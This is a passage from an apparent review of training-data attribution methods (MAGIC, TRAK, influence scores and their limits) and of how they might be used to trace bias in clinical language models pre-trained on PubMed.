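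Much better predictions are possible with more computation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. When a random 1% of the data was removed, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model. Older methods scored about 0.25 on the first task and did no better than guessing on the second.

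The language tests covered only fine-tuning, and each prediction took three to five times as much computation as training the model. Accuracy also fell when more data was removed, and replacing PubMed with hospital notes changes all of the data, which is far outside the range where the method works well.

MAGIC also fixes the random seed. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected error of a predicted result f̂ into two parts:

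E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

Here f is the actual result of retraining, which varies with the seed. Better attribution can reduce the first part, but the second comes from chance in training, and no analysis of the data can remove it. MAGIC sets the second part to zero by estimating how one particular run would have turned out with different data. A near-perfect score therefore means that the method explains that run, and researchers have to average over many runs to learn the data's general effect.

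Ordinary influence scores also depend on chance. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from three common methods varied when only the order of the training data changed. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how data affects the distribution of results across training runs. Some documents may change that distribution without changing its average. In a clinical model, for instance, certain text might make a run more likely to learn to use the patient's age at all.

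Even an imperfect ranking of training documents can find ones that affect a model's behaviour. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how small language models learn 15 points of grammar from Wikipedia. They set aside the sentences that directly demonstrated each point, removed the 60,000 ranked most influential among the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop appeared for every point of grammar with each of five starting seeds. Removing sentences chosen only for sharing words with the test questions lowered accuracy less. A search of PubMed for "African American" could likewise miss much of the text that shapes a model's response to the phrase.

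In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) first confirmed by retraining that a model had learned something from a known set of sentences, then tested whether influence scores could find those sentences. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences, the share from the right set was as high as 86% for one type of grammar, but at most 35% for facts. Even after the researchers deleted the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and many that mentioned only one, the models still got more than half of the previously learned facts right. Each model was trained with only one seed, so some of the facts may have been lost by chance.

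Attribution is harder when many documents teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. The attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but under 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. A large part of the problem was that only a few words in each document were important, and the rest of the text also affected the scores. Changing the loss used to compute the scores helped on a separate benchmark, where removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% before the change.

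Deleting documents may not remove a behaviour that a model learned from many of them. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues tried to reduce toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing the influence of specific words, about 2% of the total, reduced toxicity at least fourfold. A link between a disease and an ethnic group could be spread just as widely across PubMed.

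None of these evaluations follows a document's influence from pre-training through later fine-tuning on labelled patients, which a study of the Berlin models would have to do. MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each number it explains, so it would help that the hospital test's average response to "woman" over all 9,829 notes is a single number. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to measure combinations of predictions in one calculation, and tests this approach on a language model with 92 million weights, close to the size of BERT Base. A research group could use influence scores to select PubMed abstracts, remove them, and pre-train again with several seeds. As a control, it could repeat the runs with an equal number of similar, low-scoring abstracts removed instead.
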